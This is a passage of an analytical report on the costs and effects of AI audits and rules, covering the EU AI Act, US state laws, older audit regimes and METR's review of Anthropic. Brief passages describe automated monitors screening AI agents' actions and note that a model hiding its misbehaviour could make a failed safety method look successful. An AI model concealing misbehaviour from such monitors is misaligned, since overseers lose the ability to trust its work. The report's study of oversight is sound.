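| Center for Data Innovation | All | 17% | €10.9 billion |
| Renda and colleagues, if the rules covered everything | All | 17% | €5.5–11.4 billion |
| Renda and colleagues, high-risk systems only | 10% | About 11% | Up to €726 million |
| European Commission | 5–15% | Up to 4–5% | €100–500 million |

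*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) objected that the Center had applied the 17 percent to all AI spending, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, and had ignored what companies already do. CEPS was defending its own study, but the arithmetic supports its account of how the 17 percent was applied. The study's higher forecast of European AI investment from 2021 to 2025 adds up to about €182 billion, and 17 percent of that is €31 billion.

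Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, partly answered this by saying that his figure took quality management systems into account, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff had left them out of the impact assessment because most AI companies already had one, and thought including them would be misleading. Mueller also said the main question was how many AI systems the law would treat as high-risk. He was right, since raising the share from 10 percent to 100 percent multiplies the total by ten.

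The Center's figure for a small business was up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS thinks the Center added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, argued that such a cost would reduce profits by 40 percent at a firm with €10 million in turnover and a 10 percent margin. That is correct for the first year if the firm has to pay the full set-up cost. In later years, maintenance alone would take about 7 percent of the same profits. Voss called this firm the average small or medium-sized firm, but 94 percent of such firms in the EU are microenterprises, most of which could not pay €400,000. Several companies told the researchers that they might avoid regulated products. If they did, measured compliance costs would fall even though customers had lost a product.

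### The savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Commission's staff document estimated that the proposal would save €297 million to €433 million a year. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) claimed savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 for the whole package. The AI part became law on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

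At least half of the AI savings come from one change. The original Act required companies to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, and the proposal replaced this with a duty on governments to encourage training. Commission staff assumed that the old duty cost each company €1,000 a year and multiplied that by the 222,750 European companies with ten or more employees that use AI, which gives €223 million. The €1,000 figure is a judgment, though in a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary AI pledge, 36 percent put their added cost between €0 and €10,000. The 2021 estimates didn't include this duty because the Parliament and member states added it later.

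Postponing the high-risk rules accounts for another €68 million to €204 million in estimated savings. Technical standards were late, and companies expected compliance to cost more without them. Commission staff calculated an average expected increase of 34 percent from survey answers and applied it to the 2021 cost estimates, so any error in those estimates carries over. The survey had 44 responses, and about 40 percent of those asked about this increase gave no figure. The savings are the extra cost that companies avoid during the delay, and don't mean that compliance will be cheaper once the rules apply.

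The remaining savings are small. Lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies would save €2.5 million, central supervision €3.7 million, and an exemption from registering some systems €148,500. The Jacques Delors Centre, a European policy institute, called the package's estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warned that other effects could outweigh the savings. This criticism is partly justified here, because the calculation leaves out the value of the protection people lose during the delay.

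In a separate consultation of small firms, 30 percent cited uncertainty about which rules applied as a difficulty, and 12 percent cited a lack of resources. Clear guidance might therefore save them more than another exemption would.

### California and New York

The official estimate for California's SB 53 covers the state's costs but not companies' costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Planning a public computing cluster, which the bill also required, would cost another $2.5 million.

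The committee analysed a version of SB 53 that required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before the bill became law. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would also have required annual audits, and its fines for repeat violations could have reached 30 percent of the cost of a model's computing power. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a developer with billions in revenue, neither the paperwork nor the maximum fine for one violation is a large expense.

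New York's RAISE Act also applies to the largest developers. In 2025, Will Rinehart, a policy researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, used several language models to estimate the work it would require. The estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours in the first year, or $200,000 to $600,000 at $200 an hour. The threefold range shows how rough the method is, and there were no actual hours to compare the estimates with because nobody had yet complied with the law.

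### Two decades of American financial audits

Older laws are useful for comparison because companies have already paid to comply with them. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls.

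The consultancy Charles River Associates surveyed companies in 2006 about their first two years under the rule. Those with market values between $75 million and $700 million spent an average of about $1.2 million in the first year and $860,000 in the second. Larger companies spent an average of about $8.5 million and then $4.8 million. These totals include fees and internal costs. The four largest accounting firms, which earn money from such audits, commissioned the survey, but the fall in costs is plausible because companies have to design and document their controls only once.

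Larger companies paid more in dollars but much less in proportion to their size. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office compared total audit fees among companies that had implemented section 404. Those worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. Congress later exempted the smallest companies from the outside audit of controls. In 2025 the office found that companies losing this exemption saw their audit fees rise by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, not counting their own employees' time.

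An AI developer's audit costs could also fall after the first audit, but probably by less, because its models change far more from year to year than a company's accounting system does. This comparison doesn't address whether the financial audits prevented enough fraud to justify their cost.

### What Europe's privacy law cost

Survey estimates of the cost of complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, vary widely. Renda and colleagues collected several. In one, 51 percent of small businesses had spent between €1,000 and €50,000, and 18 percent had spent more. In another, by the privacy-software company DataGrail, 74 percent of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than $100,000. A consultancy put the cost at £300 to £450 per employee. The surveys probably covered very different companies, and DataGrail has a reason to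 report high costs because it sells compliance software.

Economists have also looked for costs that don't appear in compliance budgets. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the American companies, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. The comparison removes trends that affected both places equally, but it can't show whether investors held the money back or moved it to American start-ups, and it covers only the first few months.

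Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect in May 2018, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy. Most of the evidence compares the same store before and after the law took effect, so other changes in the app market at that time could explain part of the drop.

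If these studies are roughly right, GDPR did the most harm by keeping new products from being built. An AI rule could similarly keep small developers from building products, but this is less likely if the rule applies only to the largest developers, as SB 53 does.

### The same kind of bill at two companies

A $20 million audit programme would cost a large AI developer far more than the published guesses for even a level 4 audit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The programme would cost about 0.2 percent of that, or about four and a half hours of spending. If the $20 million covered a year of audits, it would be about 0.05 percent of the year's computing and infrastructure spending at the same rate.

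A $200,000 compliance bill is a hundredth the size of a $20 million one, but it would take 4 percent of a small firm's $5 million yearly revenue. If the firm's profit before the bill is a tenth of its revenue, the bill takes 40 percent of that profit. For Anthropic, 4 percent of a year's computing spending would be $1.6 billion.

The difference comes from fixed costs. In the EU study's formula, half of most set-up costs and all of the yearly maintenance stay fixed as a company grows. A firm with ten employees and no quality management system would pay at least €177,000 in the first year, or about €17,700 per employee. A firm with 100 employees would pay at least €264,000, or about €2,600 per employee. The same bill can become trivial within a few years as a company grows. Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing in 2023, so the $20 million programme would have equalled 4.6 percent of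 that spending. That is a higher percentage than the small firm's bill is of its revenue.

Comparing an audit's invoice with a company's spending shows whether the company can afford the audit, but not what it gives up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was about $14 million a year per employee. At that rate, 100 employees account for about $117 million a month. If the audit programme occupied that many people for a month, most of that revenue would still come in, but losing even a fifth of it would cost more than the $20 million invoice.

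Idle computing power can add to the loss. If a review left a tenth of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure unused for two days, it would waste nearly $22 million at the third quarter's rate of spending. A company would normally use those chips for other work, so the real loss might be much smaller. The small firm has fewer ways to adapt. If all of its revenue depends on one product and certification delays the launch by three months, it loses $1.25 million in sales, more than six times its compliance bill.

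An invoice can also overstate the cost of a rule, because it may include work the firm would have done anyway. The EU study subtracted 36 percent for such work. If the same share applies to the small firm, it would have spent $72,000 on the required testing and record-keeping without the rule, and the rule adds only $128,000 to its spending.

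## Whether money, computing power, skilled people or time is scarcest

At the largest AI companies, money is the least scarce of the four resources an audit uses. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, WPXI reported. That would pay for about 25,000 audits at the $3.2 million each used in the earlier example, far more than the world's evaluators could carry out. In August, Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing power. Evaluators have much less money. Whether METR can hire another person may depend on a single grant.

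A better sign of scarcity is what a company has to take from one team to give to another. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI moved resources from building models to safety work, and both published some of the numbers.

### Computing power at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of the computing power used for AI research and development went to safety work in the sample week of July 13 to 20. Within the research that AI carried out, safety's share was about 12 percent.

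Both percentages leave out the chips that serve customers. If research used half of Anthropic's computing power, safety work used 3 percent of the total, worth about $23 million that week at the third quarter's rate of spending. The two percentages also imply that safety work used a smaller share of the computing power for research led by people than of that for AI-led research. If AI-led work used a quarter of research computing, safety's share of the rest was 4 percent.

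Anthropic calls the estimates conservative. When work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability, Soni reported for Reuters. If a tenth of research computing served both purposes, counting half of that computing as safety would raise safety's share from 6 percent to 11 percent. A single week can also be unrepresentative. If a large training run doubled capability computing for that week, safety's share would fall to about 3 percent without any cut to safety work. Anthropic also warns that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

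The tests in an audit use little computing power by comparison. The earlier example of five model versions and twenty benchmarks cost $500,000, about 2 percent of that $23 million. The tests still take chips from other work, because Anthropic's chips form a single pool, but they use so few that a chip shortage is a poor reason to refuse an audit.

### Computing power at OpenAI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company doesn't have enough computing power for even its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. It had already given up video generation to concentrate on them.

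Researchers compete for chips too. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes OpenAI's lab as having 500 people and about 300 projects, which chief research officer Mark Chen helps to rank. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers must ask top executives for computing credits. People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who didn't work on language models often received no credits, or too few to test their ideas. Chen rejected this and said that long-term research still gets most of OpenAI's computing power. Both accounts could be true, since a company can give most of its chips to research and still leave a small project with none.

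If executives are refusing valuable projects, the shadow price of OpenAI's computing power is above its market price, but the gap may shrink over time. Over a few weeks, a company mostly has to divide the chips it already has. Over a longer period, a rich company can outbid other users for more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the best-funded developers together probably used less than half. Buying more will become more expensive if demand for tokens keeps growing much faster than supply, as it appeared to be doing in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

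Monitoring takes far more of those chips than an audit's tests do. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new system for watching OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for whatever it covers. With a fixed number of chips, the monitored teams would get about a sixth less done. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it would add 2 percent to the total. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for the monitoring.

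For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on models it intended to release. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run remained on hold after the pause. Given the shortage that Brockman described, the chips freed by the pause probably went to customers or other experiments, which would have reduced its opportunity cost.

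### The promise of 20 percent

OpenAI had promised computing power for safety work once before. In July 2023 it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It pledged to give this work, over the next four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge and turned down the team's requests for chips. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. After resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Fortune that the chip shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

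Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the computing power it pledged would soon have been a small share of its total. The pledge referred to computing power secured by mid-2023, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year. If its computing power grew at that rate, 20 units out of 100 in 2023 would be 20 out of 2,700 by 2026, or 0.7 percent. A pledge of 20 percent of each year's computing power would have come to 540 units in 2026, 27 times as much.

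The public had no good way to follow either number. A level 2 audit includes records of how a company allocates computing power, so auditors could have compared the team's requests with what it received. They would have needed the company to define "secured" and say whether running finished models counted. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommends that companies track how they distribute computing power, and that governments consider collecting these figures confidentially. One week of figures from Anthropic is a start, but a company could choose a flattering week. A regular series would be harder to manipulate and add little cost once the labelling worked.

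### The people Anthropic moved

By late November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from reinforcement learning, inference (running finished models) and pretraining (the first stage of training), according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. On November 30 the company announced that more than 100 others would follow, including some of its senior technical leaders.

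The announcement gave one total for the people doing all four kinds of work, but the projects it listed were mostly in security, so the total shouldn't be read as a count of alignment researchers. Anthropic built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, and began replacing other companies' software with its own. For alignment, it was improving its training data and the simulated environments in which models learn. For monitoring, it planned to check new algorithms before using them in training, to see whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

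Anthropic had just raised $81 billion and could have advertised for 100 new specialists, but it moved existing staff instead. This suggests that experienced people were harder to get than money, probably because new hires would need months to learn the company's systems. But Anthropic was also postponing its next pretraining run, which left some of the pretraining staff with less urgent work. If each person's capability research was normally worth $300,000 a month, as in the earlier example, moving 100 people gave up $30 million a month, or $15 million if the postponement halved the value of that research.

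The move also shows that engineers who build models can do at least some safety work. It doesn't relieve the shortage of outside auditors, who can't hold equity in the company. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators aren't getting the full access that employees have because companies have intellectual property to protect, which makes access "expensive and annoying". Someone who understands the secrets has to decide what each evaluator may see, and that person is likely to be senior.

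### Counting safety staff

Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* puts the number of people responsible for making AI safe at "just a few hundred" across the companies. If the number were 300, the number of people in Anthropic's latest transfer would equal a third of it. The comparison is rough because many of those transferred will work on security, which a count of safety researchers might leave out.

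Headcounts also don't show how people spend their time. An engineer who spends one day a week on safety may not be counted, while a safety researcher who spends half the week helping to launch a product is counted as full-time. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking both the number of researchers and how they divide their time. The second measure is more useful for audits. A list of job titles would not show that a hundred engineers each spend a day a week on an audit, which takes as much working time as 20 people assigned to it full-time.

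Audits might also help a company recruit. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. If an audit uses ten researcher-months, one extra researcher who joins because of it and stays for ten months makes up for that time. thezvi is more cautious, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices, whatever their actual reason for joining.

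The Irish Times reported that several senior staff, including Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left OpenAI over its shift of resources towards ChatGPT. Leike left after his team had struggled to get chips. A company that saves computing power by denying it to researchers may therefore lose those researchers, who may be harder to replace than the chips.

### What a six-week delay costs

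Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. The six-week delay in this training run will set progress back by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale work continues. Amodei writes in his essay that this work will recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it.

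The AI Futures Project thinks the loss is much smaller still. Its model gives these median estimates, as reported by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
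| 60–90-day wait | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The estimates for the two waits assume that the company continues them throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Waiting has a larger effect than the single delay because it recurs with every model, and getting each model later also slows work on the next. Lifland thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and all the results are highly uncertain. Even so, the difference between six weeks and three days is large enough that someone who equates the progress lost to an audit with the days a training run is paused may overstate that loss many times over.

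An audit before training mostly delays a product that nobody can buy yet, while an audit that holds up a release delays a finished one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". When the company announced its training delay, it had released new models just three weeks earlier, on November 9, so customers had lost little by then.

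A week of delay also means forgoing more progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a six-week review spans as much improvement as a 12-week review would have a year earlier, or about 8 to 18 weeks across the plausible range. Faster progress also makes a review's findings go out of date sooner.

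Some safety work needs time that money can't replace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must slow down so that protection can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. On either view, Anthropic's delay contributes little. If it postpones dangerous capabilities by three days, it provides less than 1 percent of the first extra year.

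It is also difficult to check. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a pretraining run "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something. It is more doubtful about the 14-day wait. Security, alignment and other safety work are exempt once a model is cleared for internal use, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

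Embedded evaluators could check this with few resources. They would need the start dates of training runs and a log of the jobs that used each new model, and could then examine a sample of the jobs labelled as safety work. The check would take some of the engineers' attention but no extra weeks of training time.

### When AI does the research and the checking

If AI can do what scarce specialists do, a company can use chips in place of people. In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended AI safety problem. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97 percent of the performance gap in the task, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

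Nine agents working in parallel without a break would finish 800 hours of work in under four days. Each agent costs about $22.50 an hour, while a researcher paid $80,000 a month, as in the earlier example, costs around $460. At those prices, an agent is cheaper even if it needs 20 hours to do what the researcher does in one. But if the company is so short of chips that they are worth twice their price, the agent is cheaper only if it needs less than about ten hours.

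Level 2 auditors repeat some of a company's own tests, and AI agents could probably take over much of that job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later.

Other parts are harder to hand over to AI. The agents in Anthropic's experiment had a score to improve, but Chan and colleagues warn that safety is harder to measure than capability, so safety research may speed up less. A model that hides its misbehaviour can also make a failed method look successful. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI, but found that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. Constantin (2026) writes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued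 by the man running research* that OpenAI reported 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The ratio does not show how much of the agents' work a specialist would have accepted.

More agents also create more work to check. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. One automated monitor screened each action before it was taken and blocked roughly 21,000 of the billion or more decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases.

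If each of those 50 cases takes an hour, they occupy little more than one full-time employee. Having people read every flagged transcript would take about 2,500 employees, many times the safety staff in Mint's count. Anthropic therefore has to rely on AI for nearly all of this work, and the few human hours are most useful where the automated reviewers are likely to be wrong. For instance, a specialist might examine cases the system dismissed to find out what it misses.

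Chan and colleagues describe how this could make oversight easier or harder. Agents keep detailed logs, work under constant monitoring and free researchers from routine tasks, all of which helps oversight. But companies might use the savings to employ fewer researchers, and those who remain might lose the detailed knowledge needed to notice an error. To track the shift, Chan and colleagues suggest measuring the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than staff.

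If chips become scarcer than skilled people, outside evaluators could depend more on the companies they assess. METR can hire an expert with a donor's money, but it has received tokens from those companies. If agents do most of the testing, evaluators will need many more tokens, and a company that runs short of chips could limit an audit by giving them fewer tokens. A donor who wants evaluators to stay independent may soon have to pay for their computing power as well as their salaries.

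## Whether audits change what companies do

An audit is worth the resources it uses only if someone behaves differently because of it. In the earlier example, a $3.2 million audit was worth $7.2 million to a company certain to fix any fault the auditors found. If the company acts on fewer than about 44 percent of such findings, the audit costs more than it saves.

A company may also change its behaviour before the auditors report anything, because it expects an honest report to have consequences. Measuring this effect requires comparing similar firms that face different audits, since a list of findings doesn't capture it. The best such comparison comes from Indian factories.

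### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. For example, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports.

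Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator never followed up on them, but they lost.

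The economists and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen by lottery, stayed on the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so plants could no longer choose a lenient auditor. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

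Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. The new rules cut such reports by 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the drop wasn't due to more honest firms taking over the work.

A survey about six months after the last audit visits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). That average drop was modest, but the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders.

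The new audits cost about $420 more than the old ones, not counting the repeat visits. But the old audits were probably a worse use of money because the regulator ignored them.

The experiment made all its changes at once, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. A higher fee achieves little if the plant can still bribe the auditor unnoticed, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. About 30 percent of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year. Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to find ways around new rules, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

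### American companies near the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold

American companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors. When Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, urged it to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not.

Companies could originally postpone complying with Section 404 of the act if outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of that threshold. Those that had to comply reported their profits more cautiously, as Congress intended. But compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall, so investors apparently thought the better accounts were worth less than they cost.

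Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay reached a more favourable conclusion in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), which covers small companies that were exempt from the outside audit of controls between 2007 and 2014. They estimate that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees. But some companies failed to disclose weak controls and left them unrepaired, which cost $719 million in earnings. Share prices were also slow to reflect the hidden weaknesses, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. The two losses shouldn't simply be added together, because much of the $935 million is money that buyers who overpaid lost to sellers.

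Both results can be right. Iliev studied the first years of the rule, when companies were paying to design and document their controls. His comparison covers both the managers' own assessment and the outside audit. Ge and her colleagues studied later years and the audit alone. They also had to estimate which exempt companies had hidden weaknesses, and they did not count the companies' staff time in the savings.

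Neither study can show how section 404 affects the largest companies, where a fraud would do the most damage, because all of them must comply and there are no similar exempt companies to compare them with. The same problem would arise with a law that required audits of every frontier AI developer.

### Hiring software in New York City

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for racial and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

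*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 students, who spent up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, with only 11 employers having published both.

Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if the software outweighs every other factor in a decision or overrules a human's decision. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so two companies could use the same program and reach opposite conclusions. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using the software for jobs in New York, but nobody can tell whether this made hiring fairer.

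Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a program accepts 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet auditors told the researchers in a companion study that many programs on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

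Not publishing an audit may have been cheaper for employers. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while evidence of bias could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. The law also doesn't require employers to fix or abandon a biased program. Most employers rent their software, so they and their auditors usually can't examine its inner workings or training data.

The study covers only the law's first months and employers that tend to hire graduates of one university. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices sent to applicants. Enforcement still looked weak two years later. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller judged it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to AI Audits USA, city officials had found one problem among 32 companies, and the Comptroller's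 team found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

The results show that employers can avoid most of the effect of an audit law if the law lets them decide whether it applies to them and doesn't require anyone to act on a bad result. They don't show that bias audits are useless.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In 2026 METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the review from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If each employee costs $400,000 a year, as assumed earlier, their time cost about $210,000. Two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject also spent time on the review, meeting METR frequently, collecting data and commenting on the analysis.

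METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, staff numbers and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR's main finding was that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled. On Anthropic's index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates of 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

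Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. METR's review therefore added fairly little to the number, but it persuaded many people to expect faster progress, thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration. An outsider's estimate can be valuable even when it is close to the company's, because more people believe it.

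The review also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

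In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published this disagreement in November, so it doesn't show Anthropic overruling a warning before using the models.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement on X, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to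 check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

### What Anthropic did afterwards

Less than four weeks after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait before it uses new models in research. Little besides the timing suggests a connection. According to WPXI, Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had led to the delay. Anthropic had told investors in October, before METR's report appeared, that it was postponing a training run. Amodei had also called for a slowdown earlier, on September 12, when METR was only a month into its work.

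METR's early results may still have influenced McCandlish, since its staff were talking to Anthropic's researchers throughout. But it seems more likely that the same worry about AI improving itself led to both the review and the delay. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, along with new safety measures, though he also said many of METR's conclusions matched what he already thought.

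METR's influence on what Anthropic writes is easier to trace. In 2025 METR reviewed drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models would sabotage its work. According to METR (2025), METR asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions.

In May 2026 METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, a risk Anthropic had rated "very low". METR criticised the size and wording of a staff survey Anthropic relied on. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do the research alone. By November METR had found such a speed-up, so its objection was a good one. METR had expected Anthropic to revise the public report, according to a summary reposted by AI Today.

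A better report can improve later decisions, but it isn't the same as a safer model.

### Checks that led to a fix, a delay or a disclosure

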